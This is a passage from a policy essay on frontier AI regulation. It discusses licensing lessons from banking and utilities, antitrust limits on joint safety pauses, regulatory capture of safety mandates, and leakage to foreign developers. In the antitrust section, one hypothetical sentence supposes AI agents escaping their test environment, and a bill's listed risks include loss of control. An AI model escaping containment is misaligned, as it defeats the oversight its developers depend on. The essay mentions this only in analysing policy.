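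The bill would require developers to do much of what President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invites them to do. The order set up a voluntary review of up to 30 days and, according to MeriTalk, expressly does not authorise mandatory licences or permits. Gottheimer's bill went to two committees and, like the FRONTIER Act, will expire with the current Congress unless it passes.

### Public duties in a licence

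A licence could combine industry-wide rules with new corporate duties, because its conditions can include a public purpose as well as safety tests. OpenAI agreed with two attorneys general to consider only public safety when it decides whether to release a model, and Congress could require the same of every licensed developer.

An agency would enforce this duty, so enforcement would not depend on a stockholder with 2 percent of the shares. Stockholders could not vote to remove the duty, and xAI could not have escaped it by filing papers in Nevada. The agency could also replace an outdated safety test without waiting for a company to amend its charter. Elizabeth Warren's proposed federal charters would also have put public duties under federal law, but they would have applied to large companies in every industry.

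Senate negotiators discussed a similar approach in September 2026. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a proposal under which the Secretary of Commerce could require a developer to prove it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. Negotiators also discussed letting companies challenge a blocked release in federal court. Reuters could not determine which steps would count as reasonable.

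That uncertainty could leave the duty as weak as a PBC's mission. The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 gives banks a duty to help meet the credit needs of their whole communities, including poorer neighbourhoods. Examiners rate each bank's record, and regulators consider the rating when the bank wants to merge or open a branch. About 98 percent of banks have passed in recent years, probably because examiners are easily satisfied, though it's possible that nearly all banks serve their communities well. The banks' duty has more force when a bank wants to merge, because regulators can refuse permission.

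Public enforcement also makes the company depend on whoever runs the government. If officials had also controlled Anthropic's licence during its dispute with the Pentagon, they could have threatened the whole company for showing restraint. To limit this risk, a licensing law would need fixed grounds for withdrawing a licence, independent commissioners and a quick appeal to a court.

### How well licensing has worked

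Banking has the longest record of licensing, and that record is better on protecting depositors than on preventing failures. About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933. In 1934, the first year of federal deposit insurance, nine insured banks failed. Many of the banks that failed earlier were also licensed, so licensing alone cannot explain the improvement. Insurance gave customers less reason to panic, and many of the weakest banks had already closed.

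Between 2008 and 2013, 489 insured banks failed, nearly 6 percent of those open when the crisis began. The failures cost the insurance fund about $73 billion, but insured depositors lost nothing. Supervisors had often seen trouble coming. A Senate investigation found that examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at Washington Mutual in the five years before its collapse in September 2008, which was the largest bank failure in American history. Its supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, got 12 to 15 percent of its revenue from fees the bank paid. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, had switched to the same agency in 2007.

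Ball's plan also lets companies choose their supervisor. To discourage them from choosing the weakest one, the plan lets the commission revoke a private body's licence, which would end the legal protection of every developer it had certified. Developers would then have reason to avoid a body with careless clients. But if one body had certified most of the industry, the commission might hesitate to punish so many companies at once.

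The crisis also tested voluntary supervision. From 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks use a more flexible capital rule if they accepted supervision of the whole group, and five joined. By the end of September 2008, Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, Bear Stearns had been rescued through a sale, Merrill Lynch had agreed to be sold, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. The commission's chairman, Christopher Cox, closed the programme and said it was clear that "voluntary regulation does not work". Ball's plan offers legal protection instead of looser capital rules, but it too relies on companies deciding that the benefit outweighs the burden of supervision.

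Regulators find it hard to withdraw a licence from a company that people need, as the history of utilities shows. In 2010 a gas pipeline owned by Pacific Gas and Electric exploded in San Bruno, California, and killed eight people. The state fined the company $1.6 billion, and a jury later convicted it of six felonies. In 2020 it pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter over a wildfire started by its equipment. It kept its licence because millions of customers depended on its wires and pipes. If hospitals and banks came to depend on one developer's models, officials would face the same difficulty, although customers can switch AI suppliers more easily than they can switch utilities.

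Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed on 10 March 2023 after customers withdrew $42 billion in one day. Congress had loosened the rules for banks of its size in 2018, and the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that the looser approach had weakened supervision. Examiners had still found many of the problems, and the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. The government protected all of its depositors, including those above the insurance limit, at a cost first estimated at $20 billion.

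The FDIC can repay depositors after a bank fails, but compensation cannot undo a biological attack. An AI licence would therefore have to rely on making companies fix problems before they cause harm, which is the part of bank supervision with the weaker record. Federal Reserve staff had spent more than seven months preparing an enforcement action over Silicon Valley Bank's risk management and had not finished when the bank collapsed. Developers release new models every few months, so a regulator working at that speed would often be correcting a model that the company had already replaced.

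## Safety agreements among competitors and antitrust law

Competing developers could agree to hold back sooner than a regulator could make them, because a regulator needs a statute, a budget and time to learn. If all the developers promised to test their next models for three more months and kept the promise, none would lose customers to the others because of the delay. In the two-firm game, keeping such a promise would earn both firms the same profits as they would earn under the fine. The obstacle is antitrust law, which exists to stop competitors from making deals of this kind.

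### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts read this as a ban on unreasonable restraints, because almost any contract restrains somebody. They judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the harm to competition against benefits such as a better product. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering the companies' reasons. These include agreements to fix prices or limit output, and a joint promise to release nothing new for three months looks much like an agreement to limit output.

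Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. A developer that delays a model on its own does not violate it, and neither does a rival that notices and independently decides to wait too. If the two promise each other to wait, the Justice Department can prosecute them, state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government takes no action, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

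### Safety as a defence

The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society argued that engineers who competed on price would do worse work and endanger the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the fear was justified. It called the argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so judges could not reopen the question for one industry. It added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

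The ruling is a problem for anyone who accepts the market account. To defend a joint delay, developers would have to argue that competition makes them careless. The engineers made the same argument and lost, so developers could lose too, even if they are right about the economics.

The Court did accept that a profession's rules may promote competition, so companies could defend a standard that helped customers compare how safe different models are. Felstead (2026) adds in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that judges might be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the developers. But he expects a developer's lawyers to care more about the possibility of years of litigation.

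### Threat warnings, common tests and joint pauses

| Agreement | How a court would probably treat it | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Warning each other about attacks and dangerous model behaviour | Rule of reason; usually lawful | Discussing prices, customers or release dates |
| Using a common safety test | Rule of reason; lawful if each company decides for itself what to do with the results | Shutting out rivals, or promising not to release a model that fails |
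| Pausing training together | Possibly condemned outright as a limit on output | Binding commitments, monitoring and penalties |

If OpenAI told Google and Anthropic how its agents escaped their test environment in July, the warning would raise little legal concern. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to break the law. Companies are still nervous. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He said its members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it at all. Distillation means training a model on the outputs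 of someone else's model.

A shared safety test is also usually lawful, although companies have abused safety standards before. In the 1980s American steel companies feared that a new electrical code would allow plastic pipes for wiring. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the change, which failed by four votes. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court let an antitrust verdict against one of the companies stand. Companies can also use a standard to limit how much any of them does. In 1969 carmakers settled a government suit that accused them of using joint research to delay pollution controls. AI developers could do something similar by agreeing not to test more thoroughly than the standard required.

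The joint pause is the hardest agreement to defend under antitrust law. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops working on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. Work resumes once someone finds a way to reduce the danger. The legal risk is small if each company remains free to ignore the notice, but large if the companies sign a contract to stop. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor would be easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still hold back another company's products.

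Developers want their rivals to commit to a pause, accept inspections and pay if they cheat. These features make a pause work, but they also make it legally dangerous, because a plaintiff would use them to prove that an agreement existed.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July senior employees of several developers signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the letter acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. This request was the safest kind of joint action under antitrust law, because the Supreme Court held in *Noerr* (1961) that competitors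 may lobby together for a law, even one that benefits them.

Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" followed on 12 September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating with other countries. He also asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed with him the same day. Altman also promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

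The companies agreed less than they appeared to. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar et al., 2026) compares their policy statements. Anthropic wanted an agency that could block dangerous models. Google preferred that developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body under government supervision. OpenAI wanted more government testing but did not address whether the testers could stop a release. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejected government review before release and warned that delaying a model "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead.

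President Trump dismissed the calls on 14 September. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not need a waiver. Lehane's position is compatible with Amodei's caution because the talks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, seem to have concerned safety measures and not a joint slowdown.

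On 18 September four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and asked to represent other subscribers nationwide. They argue that the essay and the replies amounted to an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, but say competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The weak point in their case is that agreeing with an essay is not obviously a promise to do anything. Anthropic and Google both announced new models before the end of the month. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that in November the judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the other defendants in what appears to be the same case. That decision did not settle whether the companies broke the law.

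The suit may discourage companies from cooperating even if it fails. Four companies now have to defend public statements in court, although Amodei's essay acknowledged the antitrust problem and asked the government for a waiver.

On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord. The Associated Press reported that it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump described it as "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Its reported terms cover how each company supervises itself and do not limit how fast anyone trains or releases models. That makes the accord easy to defend under antitrust law, but it also leaves companies free to race.

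### Lawful ways to cooperate

Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's Antitrust Division, said that any developer with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. But a written response often takes months, and the three-month delay would be over by then. The response also states only what the agency itself intends to do, so customers and state attorneys general could still sue, although a court might find the agency's view persuasive.

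The agencies could issue general guidance more quickly. In late 2024 they withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and they have asked for public comments on a replacement. Most of the antitrust experts polled in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) wanted guidance and opposed an exemption. One warned of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". The Justice Department published guidance on AI in December, but STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes it as advice to prosecutors on judging a company's own compliance programme, rather than guidance on collaboration between competitors.

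Developers could ask an independent body, open to small companies and outside experts, to write the safety test. Since 2004, federal law has required courts to judge such bodies' standards by the rule of reason, and a body that notifies the government in advance owes only actual damages if it loses an antitrust suit. These protections do not cover the participating companies, so they would still have to avoid promising each other to hold back models that fail.

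Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced S. 5105, which would create an antitrust exemption, on 23 July 2026. The Office of Sen. Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) presents the bill as a defence against Chinese theft of American models and lists Google among its supporters. The bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would also let companies agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI, provided they act solely to reduce listed risks. These include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and AI that improves itself dangerously.

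Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before a joint delay, but they would not need its approval. The notice would stay secret, and the bill sets no maximum length for a pause. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no substantial part of the agreement served another purpose. That could be difficult, since a joint pause would also save each company the cost of training a new model. The government could ask a court to stop a pause that was likely to increase the listed risks overall, perhaps by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

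The express ban on price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts applies only to the part of the bill about sharing information. Companies that used a pause to raise prices would probably fail the purpose test anyway, but applying the ban to both parts would be safer.

S. 5105 is before the Senate Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *S. 5105 (119th)*, 2026). Supporters also sought an exemption through the annual defence bill. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had earlier secured a narrow one. Congress was still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December, and it is unclear whether the final version will include the exemption. If it does not, S. 5105 will expire with the current Congress in January.

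**A government order.** If Congress required developers to stop training when a model passed a danger threshold, they would be obeying a law and would need no agreement with one another. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely to happen soon. An American state could also order a pause within its borders. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a Californian programme that restricted raisin sales to keep prices up, because the state had imposed it. This protection from antitrust law applies only if the state is really in charge. In 2015 the Court denied it to a North Carolina dental board, run mostly by practising dentists, that had driven cheaper teeth-whiteners out of business. A state AI board staffed by developers and left unsupervised could lose protection for the same reason.

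### Why pauses break down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no developer paused, and none could be sure that the others would follow if it did.

Developers can still profit from cheating after they agree to restrain themselves. Suppose that two developers agree to pause for two years, and treat the profits in the two-firm game as billions of dollars per quarter. A developer that keeps the agreement earns 3 a quarter, or $24 billion in total. One that secretly keeps training earns 4 a quarter until its rival finds out, after which both race and earn 2. If the rival finds out after one quarter, the cheat earns $18 billion in total, less than if it had kept the agreement. If the rival takes six quarters, the cheat earns $28 billion. Cheating from the start is more profitable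 than keeping the agreement if it stays secret for more than a year.

The pause is weaker still if it has a fixed end date, because a developer can cheat in the last quarter, when its rival has no time left to respond. A pause that ends when a model passes a test is therefore more stable. The pause is also weaker if a few months of secret cheating would give a developer a permanent lead, because getting caught later would hardly matter.

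Courts normally award damages for a broken contract, but they won't enforce an illegal agreement. If a safety agreement among AI developers violated antitrust law, a developer that complied could not sue one that didn't. S. 5105 would make such agreements legal, though it sets out no remedy for breaking them.

### What verification would change

Verification shortens the time a company can cheat undetected. Large training runs use tens of thousands of chips for weeks, so inspectors with access to data centres and computing records would have a good chance of noticing one. They would find it harder to tell a training run from serving customers, or to spot small experiments that make the next run cheaper. The evaluators whom Amodei and Altman have promised to admit could do some of this checking, since they would already be inside the companies. Anthropic adds that a credible pause requires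 settling in advance what starts it, what ends it and who decides disputes.

The inspectors would also see secrets that competitors must not share, such as release plans and customer lists. They could report the details to a government agency and tell the other developers only whether everyone was keeping to the pause. This arrangement would reduce the risk of collusion, but it would not make an agreement to limit output lawful. The developers would still need an exemption or an order.

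Catching cheats would not be enough to sustain a pause in AI development. Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed studies of price-fixing cartels and found that they lasted about five years on average, although many collapsed within a year. Cheating destroyed some, but new competitors and changing market conditions were bigger problems. A pause among the leading American developers would face the same threat from companies that never signed, at home or abroad. AI also changes faster than most of the markets in those studies, so the developers would have to keep renegotiating what the pause covered.

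## Whether safety mandates entrench the largest firms

A cartel's members gain when a government keeps out newcomers, who could break it up. A safety mandate could do the same for today's AI developers, even if nobody intended it. If only a few companies can afford to comply, the others will sell themselves to those few or stop building frontier models. Critics call this regulatory capture, meaning that regulation comes to serve the firms it regulates. Their concern is serious because the same duty can burden a small company far more than a large one.

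### How a burden becomes an advantage

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a few companies while costing each customer a few dollars a year. The companies therefore hire lobbyists and support friendly politicians, while most customers never hear of the rule. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not let any new long-distance carrier start since the board's creation in 1938. Townhall's opinion column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the same record to argue against a federal approval process for AI.

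A company can gain from a rule without controlling the regulator. Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a firm can profit from a cost increase that also falls on itself. Suppose every firm in a market charges $10, and a new rule adds $1 to the leading firm's cost per unit and $3 to each rival's, raising the price to $12. The leader now makes $1 more per unit, only because the price rose by more than its own cost, and it comes out ahead unless it loses many customers. An audit fee is the same however much a developer sells, so it has little effect on the price of the next sale, but it can keep a rival from entering the market.

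Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why such rules attract respectable support. Baptists backed laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and they argued for those laws in public. Bootleggers liked the same laws because they profited when the legal shops closed for a day.

After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, new US coal-fired power stations in effect had to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal from the West. Environmental groups supported the requirement, as did eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, who would otherwise have lost customers to mines with cleaner coal.

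In the AI debate, safety campaigners are the Baptists, who support regulation on moral grounds, and the largest developers are the bootleggers, who stand to profit from it. Anthropic's founders may be both, since they have warned of catastrophe for years and each owns billions of dollars of stock in a leading developer.

### What a $30 million rule costs

If complying with a mandate costs $30 million a year, a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue spends 0.1 percent of its revenue on compliance, while one with $300 million spends 10 percent, which could be its whole profit.

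A revenue threshold of $500 million, like the one for the heavier duties in California's SB 53, shifts the advantage to the smaller developer, which pays nothing while the larger one still pays 0.1 percent. But it also gives a company near the threshold a reason to stay below it. A company that keeps 20 cents of every dollar of revenue makes $100 million just below the line. Once it crosses, the $30 million compliance cost means it must reach $650 million in revenue to make $100 million again. It might therefore turn customers away or push sales into the next year. The exemption might also encourage a merger, if the company sells itself to a large developer that already complies and can spread the $30 million over both businesses.

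Some French companies stay just below 50 employees, the threshold at which many labour rules begin to apply. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found more than twice as many manufacturers with 49 employees as with 50. AI start-ups have less reason to stop growing, because one that triples its revenue every year would go from $500 million to $650 million in under three months.

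Start-ups also dispute that the exemptions free them from the burden, according to Lawfare. A hospital may ask a small supplier for the same safety documents that the law requires of a large one. The FRONTIER Act's middle tier could cover a young company too. A company that just met the tier's spending threshold of $1 billion over three years would spend about 9 percent of its yearly AI budget on $30 million in compliance costs.

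The actual cost could be higher. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. That is $200 million a year, or about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its recent rate, but it would be two-thirds of revenue for a company that takes in $300 million a year. No law requires anyone to spend that much, but if regulators came to treat Anthropic's arrangement as the normal standard of care, few companies could match it.

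Even so, compliance costs much less than computing, and a newcomer that cannot raise billions for chips will not reach the frontier under any rule. Delay is a greater danger to newcomers. A start-up with $300 million in cash that spends $25 million a month will run out of money in a year, and waiting three months for test results would use up a quarter of that time.

### What happened in other industries

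The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018 and applied to companies of all sizes. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside suppliers they used for jobs such as advertising and measuring traffic. Within a week of the law taking effect, the websites were using 15 percent fewer suppliers for European visitors. They dropped small suppliers more often than large ones, so the supplier market became 17 percent more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained share. Overall, both changes had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect persisted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

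The effect on mobile apps was larger. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found that the regulation drove about a third of the apps out of Google's store and halved the number of new ones. Some of the lost apps may have depended on collecting data the law was meant to protect, so the loss may not have been entirely harmful.

Regulation probably explains only a small part of the fall in new American banks after the financial crisis. Investors founded more than 2,000 banks between 1990 and 2008, but only seven between 2009 and 2013. The FDIC had lengthened its period of close supervision for new banks from three years to seven, and in 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the crisis. But interest rates were also near zero, which made it hard to earn money from lending. Adams and Gramlich (2016), in *Where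 Are All the New Banks?*, estimated that at least three-quarters of the decline would have happened without any change in regulation.

The evidence from privacy law is the better guide to AI. Websites probably preferred large suppliers because they seemed legally safer, and a hospital buying AI might reason the same way. Unlike the AI laws, the GDPR had hardly any exemption for small firms, so it is better evidence about the effects of rules without a size threshold.

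### The dispute of 2026

The dispute intensified in September, after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of development. The next day Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the largest companies of trying to form a cartel. Gomez accepts in Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* that AI needs guardrails, but he objects to letting a few Silicon Valley companies write them. His best precedent is credit rating. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission gave official status to three rating firms without publishing criteria for others to meet. By his account, there were still only three 25 years later, paid by the companies whose bonds they rated, and they later gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities. The FRONTIER Act's verification organisations would also need official approval and be paid by the companies they judge. Gomez has a stake in the dispute,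 since Cohere competes with the companies he accuses.

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, also used the word cartel, and said that METR was not truly independent of Anthropic's investors and staff. Max von Thun, European director of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, said in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many of the companies' safety views were "very genuinely held". He still opposed letting them form a "safety cartel", because their lead over cheaper rivals is small. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

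Much of the fear concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and modify them. A Mozilla report in September estimated that such models were little more than four months behind the best closed American ones. In July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies were warning Washington about the risks of open weights. Nvidia, which sells chips to developers of every kind, organised a letter defending open models. According to Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), OpenAI and Google signed it some days late, and Anthropic had not signed by 29 July.

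Amodei answered the charge in August, writing that Anthropic designs its proposals to slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. He pointed to SB 53's exemption for smaller companies and said he wanted stricter tests for the most advanced models than for less advanced ones. He argued that AI concentrates power even without such rules, because better models need more computing. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said in September that "a serious public framework should reduce, not increase, the concentration of power", as quoted by the newsletter Amuse on X.

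### What the large companies lobbied against

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, which is evidence against the view that safety mandates mainly benefit large developers. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have left most start-ups alone. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while Elon Musk supported it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator also opposed it, so the bill did not divide large companies from small ones.

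The large companies still disagree about how strict the rules should be. In 2026, Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months and let the attorney general sue, while OpenAI endorsed a version without those terms. In the framework it published with Amodei's June essay, Anthropic calls for fines tied to a company's worldwide revenue, which would cost Anthropic far more than a small competitor.

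This record counts against the idea that the leading developers are working together to shut out rivals. It fits better with another kind of capture, which Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) warn about in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, in which the industry supports a weak federal law to block stronger state ones. They cite Washington state's facial recognition law, which passed with Microsoft's support and made audits optional, while campaigners wanted to ban police use altogether. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and now backs the FRONTIER Act, whose July text would override several state laws. If a weak federal law did block stronger state ones, the public would lose more than start-ups would.

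### Supporting a rule and profiting from it

A company may support a mandate because it hurts rivals more, because it heads off something stricter, or because it frees everyone from a costly race. In the two-firm game, the fine leaves both companies better off, and neither has to leave the market. A company's support is therefore weak evidence of whether a rule keeps newcomers out. A better test is whether the company would also accept an alternative that protects the public equally well and costs newcomers less. Producers of high-sulphur coal would have failed this test, because they had strong reason to resist a rule that let power stations burn cleaner coal instead.

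Licensing data centres could also entrench the largest firms. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Microsoft proposed in 2023 that the government license both AI models and the data centres used to train them. Microsoft is among the world's largest owners of data centres, and a strict licence could leave smaller developers with fewer places to rent computing power. Security standards that any owner could meet would be fairer.

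The effect of a limit on the pace of AI development depends on whom it covers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes five principles, including a limit on using AI to build better AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help develop its successor. A 90-day wait that delayed only the leader would cut a competitor's four-month lag to about one month, while a wait that delayed everyone equally would leave the lag unchanged. Some critics in Congress want stricter limits, including Representative Greg Casar, who called for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

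Open-weight models make the test harder to apply. Once a developer has published a model, it can no longer withdraw access or update the safeguards, and others can remove the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. The danger is real, but a law requiring developers to be able to recall their models would end open publication and benefit companies that sell closed models. A less restrictive rule could require developers to test an open model with its refusals removed and publish it only if that version was safe. In his August post, Amodei supported testing open models as they approach the frontier and said good rules should leave room for them.

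### Rules that newcomers can meet

In his Czech commentary *AI firmy samy žádají bezpečnostní brzdu*, Kinský says that AI rules should favour no particular technology, become stricter as models grow more capable, and stay affordable for small firms. He also wants independent institutions to enforce them. Several more specific choices would help, though most would reduce safety.

| Design choice | What it prevents | Possible cost |
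|---|---|---|
| Phase duties in gradually above the threshold | Firms shrinking or merging to avoid a sudden bill | A small firm may build a dangerous model with few checks |
| Fund checks through a levy on revenue | A fixed fee that only large firms can afford | The largest payers may expect influence |
| Set the required result and leave the method open | Rules that copy one company's habits | Regulators must judge unfamiliar methods |
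| Publish waiting times and give reasons for rejection | Queues that work like a ban | More work for assessors |
| Let developers take test results to a new assessor | Dependence on one assessor | Developers may look for a lenient one |
| Apply speed limits only near the frontier | A frozen ranking of companies | Followers may catch up with less care |

Several of the assessor rules come from Amuse on X, which imagines a city with three qualified bridge inspectors and a nine-month wait for an appointment. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to study the market for assessors every year, but a yearly study might arrive after a few firms had taken most of the work. Anthropic has proposed assigning assessors at random, which would also make it harder for developers to choose a friendly one. Miranda Bogen of the Center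 for Democracy & Technology warned of "regulatory moats" in a September paper. She says outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

A legislature could also attach conditions to any privileges it grants. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes antitrust protection only for developers that publish open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk checks. Smaller companies could then build on those models.

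Townhall prefers product liability to audits because an audit costs every developer about the same, while damages grow with the harm a product does. Liability is therefore easier on a careful newcomer, but also on a careless one that could never pay for the damage it caused.

### Whether corporate-purpose reform avoids the problem

Thousands of small American companies can afford to become public benefit corporations (PBCs), so requiring the status is unlikely to keep newcomers out. A PBC also doesn't have to wait for an assessor's approval before selling to customers. If Congress made the status compulsory, OpenAI and Anthropic would gain only a slight advantage from already having it.

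But stronger governance duties can favour large firms. Fan and Nguyen's safety committee would burden start-ups but not Google or Meta, which could afford its three expert directors far more easily. Making directors personally liable for catastrophic risks could have a similar effect, because start-ups would struggle to find or insure directors.

Companies also lobby over corporate law. Delaware earns much of its revenue from incorporation fees and taxes. In March 2025, after Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas and other companies threatened to leave, Delaware's legislature made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with controlling shareholders. Stigler's reasoning fits this case too, since a few controlling shareholders had a lot to gain and most other shareholders had little reason to notice. The change helps controlling shareholders at the expense of other investors, at small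 companies as well as large ones, and does little to keep new competitors out.

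## Foreign developers outside the reach of domestic rules

A federal safety mandate could bind every developer in the United States and still leave a rival in Beijing free to release untested models. If that rival picks up the customers and research that American companies give up, some of the danger moves abroad. Climate economists call this problem leakage and have studied it for years, because a carbon tax in one country can drive steel and cement production to another.

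### The leakage rate

The leakage rate is the rise in risky activity abroad divided by the fall at home. If a rule cuts risky activity at home by 100 units and foreign developers respond by adding 30, the leakage rate is 30 percent and 70 percent of the reduction remains. At 100 percent, the rule moves the activity abroad without reducing the total.

This assumes that a unit of activity is equally dangerous everywhere. If each foreign unit is twice as risky, the extra 30 units cancel 60 of the 100, and 40 percent of the gain remains. Foreign activity would have to be more than three times as risky as American activity to wipe out the gain.

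Domestic AI rules could push more activity abroad than carbon rules do, because software crosses borders easily. A steelmaker needs years to build a mill in another country, but a hospital can switch to a foreign AI model within weeks. Foreign developers may also invest more if they see the leaders pause, because they have a better chance of catching up.

Other factors lower the leakage rate. Foreign developers need advanced chips, which the United States restricts, and many customers would hesitate to send their files to a company in a rival country. Foreign developers also learn from the leaders' released models, for instance through distillation, so slower American progress might slow them too. If that effect were strong enough, the rate would be negative.

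### Evidence from carbon policy

Across 25 modelling studies, typical estimates of carbon leakage ran from 5 to 25 percent and averaged 14 percent. The average fell to 6 percent when the models included a border carbon adjustment, which charges importers for the carbon emitted in making their goods. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, a review of schemes that make companies hold permits for their emissions, also found that modelled leakage is usually lower when a scheme covers more of the world's emissions.

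Leakage is much higher when a small country acts alone. Beck, Kruse-Andersen and Stewart (2020), in *Carbon leakage in a small open economy*, estimated that increases abroad would offset about 70 percent of the emissions cut by a Danish carbon tax. An AI rule in one small country might have a similar leakage rate, but the United States is home to most of the leading developers, so a federal rule would be more like a carbon scheme that covers a large share of the world's emissions.

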